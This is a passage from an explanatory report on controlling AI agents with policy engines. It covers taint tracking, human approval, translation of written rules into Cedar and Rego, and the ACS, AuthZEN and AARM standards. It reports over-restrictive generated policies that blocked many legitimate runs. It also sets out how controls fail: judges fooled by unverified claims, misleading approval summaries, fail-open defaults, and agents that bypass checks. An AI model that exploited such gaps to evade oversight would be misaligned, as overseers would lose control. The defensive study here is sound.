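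Their system, NeuroTaint, reads an agent's log after a run and looks for all three. It compares texts by meaning instead of wording and tracks where saved notes came from. To test whether data influenced a decision, it removes or changes the data and checks whether the agent would still have made the same decision. On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a FIDES-style baseline. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both misses and false alarms.

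The comparison favors NeuroTaint because Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the three kinds of flow that it was designed to find. The scenarios mostly involve untrusted text reaching sensitive tools, whereas rule 5 is about secrets leaving the company. The tracking problem is much the same, though. The bigger limitation for an overseer is that NeuroTaint works after the event, so it can find a leaked credit file but can't stop the email that leaks it.

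The FlowSeal system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines labels with a judge and runs before the message goes out. It tracks every record that could have influenced the agent, then gives those records and the outgoing text to the judge, a model that answers only `SAFE` or `BLOCKED`. Because the judge has the records, it can recognize a paraphrase that a filter on the text alone would miss. Under this system, the agent could tell Marlow Print that the office is closed on Monday. But the judge can also wrongly clear an email that comparing labels alone would have blocked, so its error rate matters here too.

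### The price of caution

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) notes that strict label checks have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. It argues that the comparison should also include the human approvals that labels can show to be unnecessary, since many companies already have a person approve every action with consequences.

They tested this on AgentDojo, with labels for trustworthiness as well as secrecy, so that text from an unknown sender couldn't trigger a payment unchecked. These are the results with o3-mini, another old model:

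| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides data in variables | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also tells the model the labels and rules | about 17 | 59.1% |

No people took part. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would have said yes.

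Prudentia, their own system, can also ask the user to vouch for data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten calls. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for secrets, because whether private information should be released depends heavily on the situation. For the payments agent, a supervisor would therefore approve each email to an outside recipient instead of removing the label from the credit file.

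### Approval as a third outcome

Cedar can only allow or deny a request. "Ask a human" does neither, because the request stays undecided until the host obtains another fact and queries the engine again.

A host can work around this by treating certain denials as requests for approval. If the approval rule alone caused the denial, the host asks the clerk. If the transfer also exceeds the $2,500 ceiling, approval wouldn't help, so the host should refuse without asking. The drawback is that the list of statements that trigger a request for approval is in the host's code.

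The host could also put the question to the engine twice, once with the facts as they are and once with an imaginary approval added:

| Verdict on the real facts | Verdict with an approval added | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| allow | allow | runs the call |
| deny | allow | asks a human |
| deny | deny | refuses the call |

This works with any engine that returns yes or no, and the policy alone determines which calls need approval. The host must ensure that the imaginary approval is never recorded as a real one.

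The most direct way to require human approval is to add a third verdict to allow and deny. A Rego policy can return "escalate", and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification includes it as a standard verdict. The policy's author still has to rank the verdicts so that deny overrides escalate and escalate overrides allow.

With any of these methods, the host has to check the call again after the human answers. If the clerk takes 40 minutes to approve a payment, other transfers may have used up the hourly cap by then.

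Some designers avoid escalation. Tiffany and colleagues return every denial to the agent so it can correct itself, because sending blocked calls to the user would shift enforcement onto a person. They suggest a separate confirmation policy for high-stakes actions.

### What an approval record can't establish

In an example from Google's documentation, an agent may not start a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. A user tells the agent that their manager, a vice president, has approved the $50,000 budget. The judge finds this statement in the conversation and returns `ALLOW`. The manager has not confirmed the approval, so the judge has established only that a user who wants the campaign says it was approved.

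For the payments agent, the approval has to come from the clerk through a channel that neither the model nor the person requesting the payment can write to. The record can then show that clerk-07 approved $2,400 for Marlow Print at 14:48, but not whether the clerk opened the invoice, recognized the supplier or understood what the agent would do. If the agent wrote the summary on the clerk's screen, the clerk may have approved a misleading description. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers could manipulate what such prompts display, and suggest showing the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't change.

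People also stop reading approval prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a controlled study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received a dangerous command disguised as a routine request. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for auto mode. Among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts, the rate was only about 5%.

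Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and paid testers probably care less about a test project than a clerk does about the company's money. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* also reports Anthropic's caution that auto mode is no "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Still, with a catch rate as low as 13.6%, a company shouldn't assume its own clerks do well.

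A policy can require some signs of attention. It could reject an approval that came two seconds after the request appeared, require the clerk to type the amount, or refuse the fiftieth approval by the same person in an hour. A clerk can satisfy all of these rules without thinking about the payment. To test whether clerks are checking, the company could occasionally put fake payment requests in their queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many they approve.

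## Turning written rules into formal policy

The payments agent's approval rule starts out in English: each transfer needs a human's approval of the same payee and amount within the past hour. Before an engine can enforce the rule, a person or a language model has to rewrite it in Cedar, Rego or Dogwood. In 2026 several research groups tested how well models do this, and in December AWS announced a service that relies on models to do it.

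### What the approval rule leaves open

The sentence looks precise, but it doesn't settle cases like these:

| Open question | A case that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Whose approval counts? | The clerk who asked for the payment also approves it. |
| When does the hour end? | The clerk approves at 14:48, the agent proposes the transfer at 15:47, and the bank pays at 15:52. |
| Whose clock counts? | An approval is 62 minutes old by the host's clock but 57 by the approval system's. |
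| Does one approval cover two transfers? | The agent pays the same supplier the same amount at 15:10 and 15:20. |
| Can the clerk withdraw an approval? | The clerk approves at 14:48 and cancels at 14:55. |
| What is the "same payee"? | The clerk approves "Marlow Print" and the agent pays "Marlow Print Ltd". |

With two plausible answers to each of the six questions, the sentence has 2⁶ = 64 readings. A formal policy must encode exactly one of them. In Dogwood, for example, `formerly` lets one approval cover two transfers, but the `since` version doesn't. Whoever writes the policy makes these choices, perhaps without noticing.

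Take the first question. Suppose the host passes Cedar the latest approval and the name of the employee who asked for the payment. One reading of the rule is:

```
// any employee may approve
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"transfer_money",
  resource
) unless {
  context has approval &&
  context.approval.payee == context.payee &&
  context.approval.amount_usd == context.amount_usd &&
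  context.approval.age_minutes <= 60
};
```

The other reading adds one condition inside the `unless` clause:

```
  && context.approval.by != context.requested_by
```

At 14:40, clerk-07 asks the agent to pay Marlow Print $2,400. The same clerk approves the payment at 14:48, and the agent proposes the transfer at 15:10. Under the first policy, the exception applies, so the statement doesn't block the transfer. Under the second, Cedar denies the transfer because the requester and the approver are the same person.

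Both versions fit the schema and are fair translations of the sentence, which doesn't require the approval to involve another person. Most accounts departments would probably want the second version, since the usual purpose of an approval is to have another person look.

Cedar's solver can compare the two policies and return a request that they decide differently, such as clerk-07 approving their own payment. It can't choose between the policies, but a finance manager who has never seen Cedar can say whether that request should be allowed.

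### Policies that compile and pass tests

The easiest way to assess a model's translation is to compile the code and run tests on it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* did this for Rego, using 372 English statements from an existing research collection. The baseline was a single prompt asking Claude for a policy. The full system, which also uses Claude, first breaks each statement into parts, such as who may act, on what, and under which condition. It then checks the parts against the organization's vocabulary, generates Rego, and returns compiler and linter errors to the model for up to three rounds of repair.

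The system produced Rego that compiled for 54.0% of the statements, compared with 20.7% for the baseline, a single prompt. The system's policies also passed the linter and the generated tests for 50.3% of the statements, compared with 15.3% for the baseline. Most of that gap comes from statements for which the baseline produced no code. On the 77 statements where both methods produced code, 90.9% of the system's policies passed every check, compared with 74.0% of the baseline's.

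These tests are weak evidence of a correct translation, because the system builds them from the same parts as the policy. Suppose the model drops "and amount" when it breaks up the approval rule. The policy would then let an approval for $24 authorize a $2,400 transfer to the same payee, and no test would check the amount. The system also adjusts its tests to fit the policy by reading the conditions in the generated rule and adding any missing fields to the test request so that the rule allows it. The paper lists independent tests as future work and says that its measure of correctness isn't equivalence to the original intent.

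*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) starts from a longer document, an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Gemini 3 Pro drafted Cedar code from the policy, the agent's instructions and its tool descriptions. Cedar's own tools then checked the draft for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, and statements that conflict or have no effect. A second model judged whether the draft matched the English, and the feedback went back to Gemini.

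Mondl and colleagues compared their generated policy with an earlier system in which researchers had programmed 23 of the 88 rules by hand. They replayed recorded agent runs through the generated policy. Of 49 runs with adversarial prompts that had got past the handwritten rules, the generated Cedar policy blocked 42. They take this as a sign that their policy covers more of the document.

The same policy also blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to write to a record. A ban on all writing would have blocked only one more of those 86. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing, so many of the denials could be correct, but the block rate doesn't distinguish correct denials from those caused by a bad translation. Some of the Cedar rules also came from the code of the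 earlier system's tool server rather than the English policy, so the comparison isn't purely a test of translation. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch protections off when policies are too narrow.

### Policies compared with a reference

A stricter test uses Cedar's solver to compare the model's policy with one that is known to be right. Vatsa and colleagues did this with AutoCedar, which has a model write the policy only after a reviewer has approved a target for it. The process has four steps:

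1. The model proposes a schema from the document, and the reviewer approves each entry.
2. The model maps each sentence to the kinds of request it restricts.
3. It writes each condition as a very small Cedar statement. The reviewer sees the condition in plain English beside its source sentence and approves or rejects it.
4. AutoCedar combines the approved conditions into a target, and the model writes a policy to fit it.

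The target consists of floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which bound what it may allow. If *F* is everything in the floors, *C* is everything within the ceilings and *P* is the set of requests the policy permits, then the policy has to satisfy

*F* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *C*

For rule 2, the ceiling would exclude every transfer above $2,500. A policy that denied everything would satisfy that ceiling, so the target also needs a floor, such as a requirement to permit a $2,400 transfer with a valid approval. When a draft fails, the solver supplies a request that the draft decides wrongly, and AutoCedar sends that request to the model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy.

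Vatsa and colleagues created reference policies by using an ordinary program to compile 200 structured specifications into Cedar. A language model then rewrote each specification as English prose, and they tested whether AutoCedar and a direct prompt could recover the policy from that prose. Both methods used GPT-6-Luna and the same schema. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89.0%), compared with 132 (66.0%) for the direct prompt.

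AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases, and all 197 policies met their own targets. In the 19 that still differed from the reference, the target was wrong. Seventeen of those 19 targets required the policy to allow something that the reference denied.

The evaluation also used three real requirements documents, for which each method had to write its own schema. Out of 316 requests, AutoCedar's schemas could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct prompting's schemas could express 253, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly. Nearly all of direct prompting's errors came from one medical-records document, where its schema defined actions and resources too broadly for the policy to make the distinctions the document required.

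Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested whether models can write a correct policy in one attempt without a solver. Each of the 375 test scenarios came with a schema and a target of the kind AutoCedar builds. In one, a finance manager may pay invoices only during business hours, and unapproved invoices only from the company network. A natural draft has one permit for approved invoices during business hours and another for managers on the network. This policy is valid Cedar and looks correct, but the second permit omits the hours, so a manager on the company network at midnight can pay any invoice.

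Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar in every scenario but met the whole target in 30.7% of them. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.9% of scenarios and met the whole target in 33.6%. Both models failed a larger share of the checks against excessive access than of the checks against excessive restriction (39.6% versus 12.4% for Claude Opus 5). Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on about 5,400 verified examples, which raised its rate of meeting the whole target to 46.9%.

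Feedback from the solver helped more than the last stage of that training. Before that stage, the model met 42.9% of the targets. One round of repair raised this to 64.0% when the model received descriptions of the failed checks and example requests, but to 45.3% when it was told only that it had failed. A company should therefore give a model access to a solver before considering whether to train it.

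| Work | Valid code | Passed its tests or target | Equivalent to a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Rego | 54.0% | 50.3% | not measured |
| Mondl and colleagues, Cedar | checked, no rate given | block rates only | not measured |
| Vatsa and colleagues, Cedar with solver feedback | 98.5% | 98.5% | 89.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Cedar by GPT-6 Astra in one attempt | 97.9% | 33.6% | not measured |

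Direct prompting matched the reference in 66% of cases in one experiment, but in the other, even stronger models met the target in only about a third. The experiments used different scenarios and also got their correct answers in different ways. Vatsa and colleagues compiled their references from the specifications. Zhou and colleagues had AutoCedar generate the targets from the English, and checked only a sample of them against the English. A model that reads an ambiguous sentence differently from AutoCedar fails even if its reading is reasonable. But AutoCedar's targets were wrong in only about a tenth of the 200 cases, so faulty targets probably explain only part of the gap.

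### The author's intent

Even the 89% figure doesn't show that a model can work out what a rule's writer meant. In that experiment, the precise specification existed before the English description, so there was a definite correct answer. Vatsa and colleagues note that the descriptions are also more explicit than real requirements documents. A company writing the approval rule has only the sentence, and if nobody has considered whether clerk-07 may approve their own payment, there is no reference policy to compare the model's output against.

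Compiling a policy shows that its code is well formed, and passing tests shows that it gives the expected answers for the tested requests. An equivalence check shows that two policies permit the same requests, including any that both permit by mistake. None of these checks detects a rule that the company forgot to write down.

The schema can also make a correct policy impossible to write. In an example from AutoCedar, a band's members may download tracks from its albums. If the schema records only that someone has the role "band member", a member of any band can download the tracks, and no later check can find the mistake. Likewise, if the payments schema has a single true-or-false field called `approved`, no Cedar policy can check that the clerk approved this payee and this amount.

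AutoCedar handles intent better than the other systems because a reviewer answers small questions and the system records which sentence each answer relates to. If the finance manager later decides that clerks can't approve their own payments, only the affected conditions go back for review. But Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested the process with human reviewers. In a smaller study, 14 people compared policies from AutoCedar with policies from direct prompting and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers, which shows only that readers found them the better of the two.

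The experiments also provide little evidence about rules that depend on the past, because Zhou and colleagues excluded requirements that need an agent's history or a total across requests. That would exclude the hourly cap, and it would exclude the approval rule unless the application already stored the approval as a field.

### Plain language in AgentCore

AWS's AgentCore can also turn plain language into Cedar. According to Vatsa and colleagues, it checks the draft only for general faults, such as conflicting statements, and has no approved target for each requirement to compare the draft against. Both versions of the approval rule above would therefore pass these checks.

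Checks like these reveal even less about a Dogwood draft. Cedar's analysis can't examine the contents of a temporal condition, so it won't detect that a model wrote `formerly` where the company wanted each approval to cover a single payment. Before using a Dogwood policy that a model wrote, a company should test it on short invented histories, like the cases in the table of open questions. The person responsible for the rule should first decide the right verdict for each history, without looking at the policy.

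### AWS Greenlight

AWS announced Greenlight at its re:Invent conference in December 2026 and has released it as a preview. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for it on the grounds that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same arithmetic applies to translating written rules into formal policy. If a model had an independent 89% chance of translating each of the payments agent's seven rules correctly, it would get all seven right only 44% of the time.

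According to CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a developer using Greenlight installs an extension for Kiro, AWS's coding tool, or a plugin for Claude Code or Codex, and types "govern my agent". A language model then drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and business data, and from the agent's past behavior. Teams can also state rules in their own words.

Greenlight checks the rules before they take effect. It looks for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. For the payments agent, permissions to read confidential records and to email outsiders might each look harmless, but together they let the agent leak those records.

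Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says the solver searches every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. Rules can also depend on what has already happened in the task. Dogwood's temporal conditions lack this sort of analysis, although Dickson adds that the solver leaves some questions unanswered.

A gateway outside the agent checks each tool call against rules that the agent can't see or change. The agent can't use any tool or network destination that nobody has approved. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Info-Tech, asks what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. An unapproved tool is denied by default, but it's less clear what happens when the agent uses an approved tool in a way nobody anticipated.

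Greenlight's proofs depend on several assumptions, which Dickson praises AWS for documenting. The analysis assumes that each tool reports its own actions accurately, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the consequences. It can't determine who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies that fact. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so "Marlow Print Ltd" could be a problem here too. The permission check applies only to the runtime and gateway that the customer names and doesn't establish that the agent has no other route. Dickson also says that the mathematics can prove a rulebook consistent but can't prove it right.

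After deployment, Greenlight proposes new rules when it meets new situations, and the team compares and approves them. AWS expects this to reduce the number of cases that need a human. But people may approve these proposals as readily as they approve permission prompts, and unlike a mistaken approval of one transfer, a mistaken rule affects every later call it covers.

Greenlight can be used with agents that run outside AWS. It works inside Claude Code and Codex, which other companies make, and with open-source agent sandboxes as well as AgentCore. But Bellamkonda points out that AWS has published no export terms, so a company that writes its rules in Greenlight can't yet know whether it could move them to another vendor.

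## A common contract between policies and agent frameworks

A company with rules in Cedar or Rego still has to connect them to an agent. The engines for both languages evaluate a request that is already complete, and Microsoft argues that they have no model of an agent's loop. A policy doesn't determine when the host requests a decision, which facts it collects first, or what it does with the result.

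Each framework fills this gap in its own way. OpenAI's agent library has guardrails on input and output, Microsoft's Semantic Kernel has filters, and LangChain has callback handlers. Suppose one developer has the payments agent's host query the policy engine before each tool call, and another has it query the engine before the final reply to the user. Both load the same Rego file with a $2,500 ceiling. In the second program, the engine rejects a $9,000 transfer only after it has gone through.

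Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026 to settle these questions once for all frameworks. Geordie AI's *Geordie Extends Microsoft Partnership to Support Agent Control Specification* gives the specification's earlier name as Agent Shield. The rules are still written in Rego or Cedar rather than a new policy language, and ACS standardizes what happens around them.

### From snapshot to verdict

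ACS comes with software that sits between the host and the policy engine. A check runs like this:

1. The host assembles a snapshot, a JSON document with everything it knows that a rule might need.
2. ACS picks out the part under review, such as a tool's arguments, and builds a policy input in a standard layout.
3. ACS calls any classifiers the company has set up and adds their answers to the input.
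4. The policy engine evaluates the policy.
5. ACS converts the result into one of a fixed set of verdicts, and the host enforces it.

The company sets this up in a manifest, a YAML file that lists the policies, the tools and the interception points. Microsoft defines eight of these points and calls them intervention points. The last column gives a check that the payments agent's overseers might want at each:

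| Point | When the host asks | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | before a session begins | is the approval system running? |
| `input` | before the model sees the user's request | is this user in the accounts department? |
| `pre_model_call` | before each request to the model | does the prompt contain bank passwords? |
| `post_model_call` | before the host acts on the model's reply | does the reply contain several transfers? |
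| `pre_tool_call` | before a tool runs | is the transfer under $2,500? |
| `post_tool_call` | before the tool's result goes back to the model | is this record confidential? |
| `output` | before the final answer goes out | does the answer quote a credit file? |
| `agent_shutdown` | before the session closes | is a failed transfer still unreported? |

The check at shutdown comes closest to rule 7, the duty to report failed transfers within a day. It needs a host that lists the failures and the reports, and it doesn't help if the program crashes. The list of points may not be final. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026), published on the day of the release, has five checkpoints, including one for "state", which is not among the eight points.

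Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the project's introductory file, states that each point takes a single policy. A company that wanted the transfer ceiling in Cedar, for its solver, and the hourly cap in Rego, for its arithmetic, would have to write its own adapter to attach both to `pre_tool_call`.

The classifiers in step 3 can be small models, language models acting as judges or outside web services. ACS writes each classifier's answer only under `annotations`, in a field named after the classifier. If a cleverly worded email misleads a judge, the answer may therefore be wrong, but it can't change the amount of a transfer. The policy can also attach an `evidence` object to its verdict, such as a reference to the document behind a denial. ACS copies the object into its logs, which leave out the tool's arguments by default.

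A policy can return `allow`, `deny`, `warn`, `escalate` or `transform`. On `warn`, the call proceeds and the host records a warning. On `escalate`, the host sends the call to an approval system, and must block the call if there is no such system. On `transform`, the host uses an altered version of the call, for example with a password removed. Microsoft's *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for contributors, requires each approval to be bound to the policy input for that action, so a clerk's approval of a $2,400 payment to Marlow Print shouldn't cover any other payment.

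If the manifest is malformed, a path doesn't resolve, or the policy engine fails, ACS denies the call and gives a reason that begins with `runtime_error:`. Policies are not allowed to use that prefix, so an overseer can tell these errors from denials made by a policy.

### Microsoft's email example

Microsoft demonstrates ACS with an agent that must not send email to outsiders. This is the manifest, shortened and with comments added:

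```yaml
policies:
  email_policy:                       # where the rules are
    type: rego
    bundle: ./policy
    query: data.email_agent.verdict
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:                      # when to ask
    policy_target: $.tool_call.args   # what to check
    tool_name_from: $.tool_call.name
    policy: { id: email_policy }
tools:
  send_email: { clearance: internal } # facts about the tool
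```

The expressions that begin with `$` are paths into the host's snapshot. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* builds a slightly larger version of the same agent and prints its Rego policy. Adapted to this manifest, the rule against outside email looks like this:

```
package email_agent

default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}

verdict := {
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "external_recipient_blocked"
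} if {
  input.tool.name == "send_email"
  # check only before the tool runs
  input.intervention_point == "pre_tool_call"
  # example.net stands for the outside world
  endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@example.net")
}
```

When the agent tries to write to partner@example.net, ACS follows the paths and gives the engine this input, again slightly shortened:

```json
{
  "tool": { "name": "send_email", "clearance": "internal" },
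  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "value": { "to": "partner@example.net", "body": "Hello." }
  },
  "annotations": {},
  "snapshot": { "tool_call": "..." }
}
```

All three conditions hold, so the verdict is `deny`. In the tutorial, the host's `run_tool` function gets the verdict, runs the tool only if the verdict permits it, and then sends the result to ACS for checking.

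The comparison between languages uses a Python program and a Node program, which load the same manifest and submit the same snapshot. Both get `deny`. Neither program contains an email tool, and they only compare the verdict with the expected one, so the demonstration doesn't show what each host would do next.

The tutorial also has readers break the manifest by pointing `tool_name_from` at a path that doesn't exist, and ACS then denies every call, as promised. But failing closed doesn't protect a company when a rule stops matching without causing an error. Suppose an update to the email tool renames `to` to `recipient`. The arguments are still at the path given in the manifest, but the last condition of the rule is undefined, so `verdict` falls back to its default, `allow`. Because that is a valid verdict, ACS lets the email go out. As with the transfer ceiling, the safer rule allows only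 specified values, in this case addresses at the company's own domain.

Another rule in the tutorial's policy handles email that contains a tracking token. It returns `transform` and replaces the whole body with "Your case is ready" and a blanked-out token. This works for the tutorial's one test message, but if the agent had written "We have rejected your refund" above the token, the rule would have misled the customer by replacing that sentence with "Your case is ready".

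### One core behind every language

The Python and Node programs were very unlikely to return different verdicts, because they used the same policy files and the same decision logic. Microsoft wrote ACS's decision logic once, in Rust, and the packages for Python, Node and .NET all call that compiled core. Each package converts the host's data for the core and converts the answer back. For the verdicts to differ, one package would have had to corrupt the data along the way, as could happen with an account number too long for JavaScript to store exactly.

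Sharing one core across languages is sensible because a company that runs some agents in Python and others in Node gets the same behavior in both, and Microsoft has to fix each bug only once. But a bug in the core also affects every language in the same way. If the core dropped the recipient's address, both programs would return `allow`, and a test that compared them would pass.

Microsoft describes the written specification as the source of truth. To test whether it is precise enough, another team would have to write its own core from the specification alone and run both cores on difficult inputs. Under the tutorial's policy, for example, an email to partner@example.net that contains a tracking token matches both the deny rule and the transform rule, so `verdict` has two values and Open Policy Agent returns an error. By Microsoft's rules, ACS should then deny the email and give a runtime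 error as the reason instead of `external_recipient_blocked`. The second team's core would have to return the same verdict and error code. Microsoft has shared test cases for its .NET and Rust packages, but both packages use the same core.

Two variants of the specification already exist. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a larger package that also handles agent identity and sandboxing, contains a copy that differs from the original in several ways that Microsoft lists. The June announcement describes four verdicts plus "effects", which are changes attached to a verdict. The toolkit's copy drops effects and adds `transform` as a fifth verdict. The sample manifests for both carry the version number 0.3.1-beta, so a host written for the announcement could accept the toolkit's manifest but have no code to handle `transform`.

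### The host's side of the contract

ACS keeps no state between calls. The host sends a complete snapshot each time, and the same manifest, snapshot and classifier outputs produce the same verdict. Any copy of ACS can therefore check any call, a restart loses nothing, and anyone who has saved the snapshot and classifier outputs can rerun the decision later.

The cost is that ACS can check only what the host chooses to report. Microsoft promises that controls will follow an agent from a Python service to a Node "sidecar", a helper program that runs next to the main one. The history doesn't move unless the host moves it. Suppose the payments agent has transferred $3,000 in the past hour through the Python service and then proposes the $2,400 payment to Marlow Print through the Node program, which has just started and has its own empty list:

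| Host | Transfers it reports | Total with this payment | Verdict under the $5,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python service | $1,500 and $1,500 | $5,400 | deny |
| Node program | none | $2,400 | allow |

The manifest, the policy and the core are identical, and both verdicts are correct for the facts supplied. ACS can't flag the second snapshot as faulty, because an empty list of transfers is valid and would be accurate for an agent that hadn't paid anyone.

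The cap works only if every program that acts for the agent records its transfers in one shared place and reads from it before each request. The host also has to save any confidentiality labels that a verdict attaches to a tool's result, so that later snapshots contain them. ACS specifies where some of these facts go in the input, but the company has to test whether they are true.

A policy also works only if the host calls it. In August, Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* described a demonstration bank agent whose developers had written a sound authorization check for deposit accounts. They later added loans, brokerage accounts and client records, but those services never called the check. The agent broke the authorization rule in 8% of 72 generated test cases. A stricter prompt reduced this to 6%, and an ACS policy covering all the services reduced it to zero. However, 8%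 is only about six cases, and Microsoft built the agent, the tests and the remedy.

The bank policy checks each record's `risk_tier` field and blocks access if the value is "vip" or similarly sensitive. If the field is missing, the published rule defaults to "standard". A new service that omitted the field would therefore expose its VIP records, even if it called ACS every time.

The same article reports a test of a classifier on 120 requests, some from people who claimed authority they hadn't proved. The classifier and a stricter prompt each stopped every improper action. But the agent mishandled 47% of the legitimate requests with the stricter prompt, compared with 27% with either the classifier or no new control.

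A company can't make other vendors' agents use ACS. Aviatrix, which sells network firewalls and has built a plug-in for ACS, warns that governance software can't guarantee that every agent process loads the policy and follows it. A compromised agent, or one built into a purchased product, may reach the same tools without any check. Aviatrix has a commercial interest in saying so, but the gap is real, and a company can close it only outside the agent, such as by having the bank's server accept transfers only from the checked host.

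### AuthZEN and the request

ACS covers the whole loop, while AuthZEN, the OpenID Foundation working group behind the Authorization API, standardizes only the request a host sends to a policy engine and the format of the response. Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* explains the need for this standard with the example of a host built for Open Policy Agent. The host can't use an engine for XACML, an older policy language, because that engine can't process the host's requests.

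An AuthZEN request names a subject, an action and a resource, and can add context, much as Cedar does. The payment to Marlow Print might look like this:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "payments" },
  "action":   { "name": "transfer_money" },
  "resource": { "type": "supplier", "id": "Marlow Print" },
  "context":  { "amount_usd": 2400,
                "transferred_past_hour_usd": 3000 }
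}
```

The engine returns a yes or a no. According to Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN*, it can attach further information, such as a requirement that the user first log in more securely.

The request format still lets developers describe the same action in different ways. Another developer could just as validly make the accounts gateway the resource and put the payee in the context. A rule that looks for the payee under `resource` would never match that request. AuthZEN also doesn't specify when an agent's host should request a decision, and it leaves the host to interpret any extra information in the response.

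### What an enforcement system must do

Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), introduced in a 2026 paper of the same name, defines requirements that a security product for agents must meet and leaves the design to the vendor. The goal is to establish these requirements across the industry before incompatible products make interoperability impossible.

AARM's *Conformance Requirements* has a core level with six mandatory requirements and an extended level with three more. Resilient Cyber, whose author helps lead the AARM group, describes them in detail. A conforming system intercepts every action before it runs and has no mode that lets actions through unchecked. It records the session's earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data involved, and treats any data it can't classify as having the highest sensitivity level. It evaluates each action against policy and the user's original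 request. It can then allow, deny or modify the action, ask a human ("step-up"), or postpone the decision until it has more information ("defer"). It also ties each action to an identified person and agent, and signs a receipt for every decision.

AARM differs most clearly from ACS in requiring a record of earlier actions. The ACS engine keeps no such record, so it can't conform to AARM on its own. A host that stores the history and passes it to ACS might conform, but an assessor would then have to examine the host as well, which is where the mistake with the two lists of transfers would occur. AARM is therefore the more demanding standard for the payments agent.

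AARM's check against the user's request is less convincing. Resilient Cyber describes it as a measure of "semantic distance", which compares numerical representations of two texts to estimate how far the agent has strayed from its task. This could catch an agent that was asked to summarize revenue and starts sending files to a stranger. It would probably miss an agent that was asked to pay Marlow Print $2,400 and proposes $24,000, because the two texts are almost the same.

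AARM also doesn't make policies portable. Two conforming products can each enforce all the company's rules and still be unable to read each other's policy files.

### Endorsements and documented use

The three efforts have reached different stages:

| | ACS | AuthZEN | AARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it standardizes | when to ask, what to send, how to obey | the request and the answer | what an enforcement system must do |
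| Possible answers | allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform | yes or no, with optional details | allow, deny, modify, step-up, defer |
| Who keeps the history | the host | outside the standard | the enforcement system |
| Version | 0.3.1-beta, public preview | 1.0, final | 1.0 |
| Governing body | Microsoft | OpenID Foundation | Cloud Security Alliance |

AuthZEN is the most settled. Members of the OpenID Foundation approved version 1.0 in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). Because the specification is final, it won't change. Cerbos, whose co-founder is a co-chair of the working group, accepts AuthZEN requests in its policy engine. Foojay's *An Introduction to OpenID AuthZEN and authzen-enforcer, a Java SDK* (2026) connects a Java library to Keycloak, an open-source identity server,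 through the same interface. AuthZEN therefore has working implementations by different teams, which ACS doesn't yet appear to have, but they are evidence about authorization in general more than about agents.

AARM has a single main author, Herman Errico of the compliance company Vanta, which donated it to the Cloud Security Alliance in April. Airia (2026) announced in August that its gateway for AI traffic conforms to AARM and said this had been independently verified. Claw Times reported in April that AARM's website counted 40 "conformant and aligned" companies. The count combines vendors whose products have met the requirements with vendors who only support the effort, so it is little evidence of how widely AARM is used.

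ACS has the best-known supporters but the least evidence of use. Microsoft's launch material lists KPMG and Zscaler as customers and IBM, CrewAI and others as partners, and says they have endorsed the specification and "are building" integrations. In Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, KPMG and Aviatrix describe taking part in a private preview, and IBM credits ACS with helping it build agents for clients. Microsoft's launch article attributes nearly the same statement to a different IBM employee, which suggests a prepared text. The Aviatrix plug-in is more concrete evidence because it is a product with its own technical documentation.

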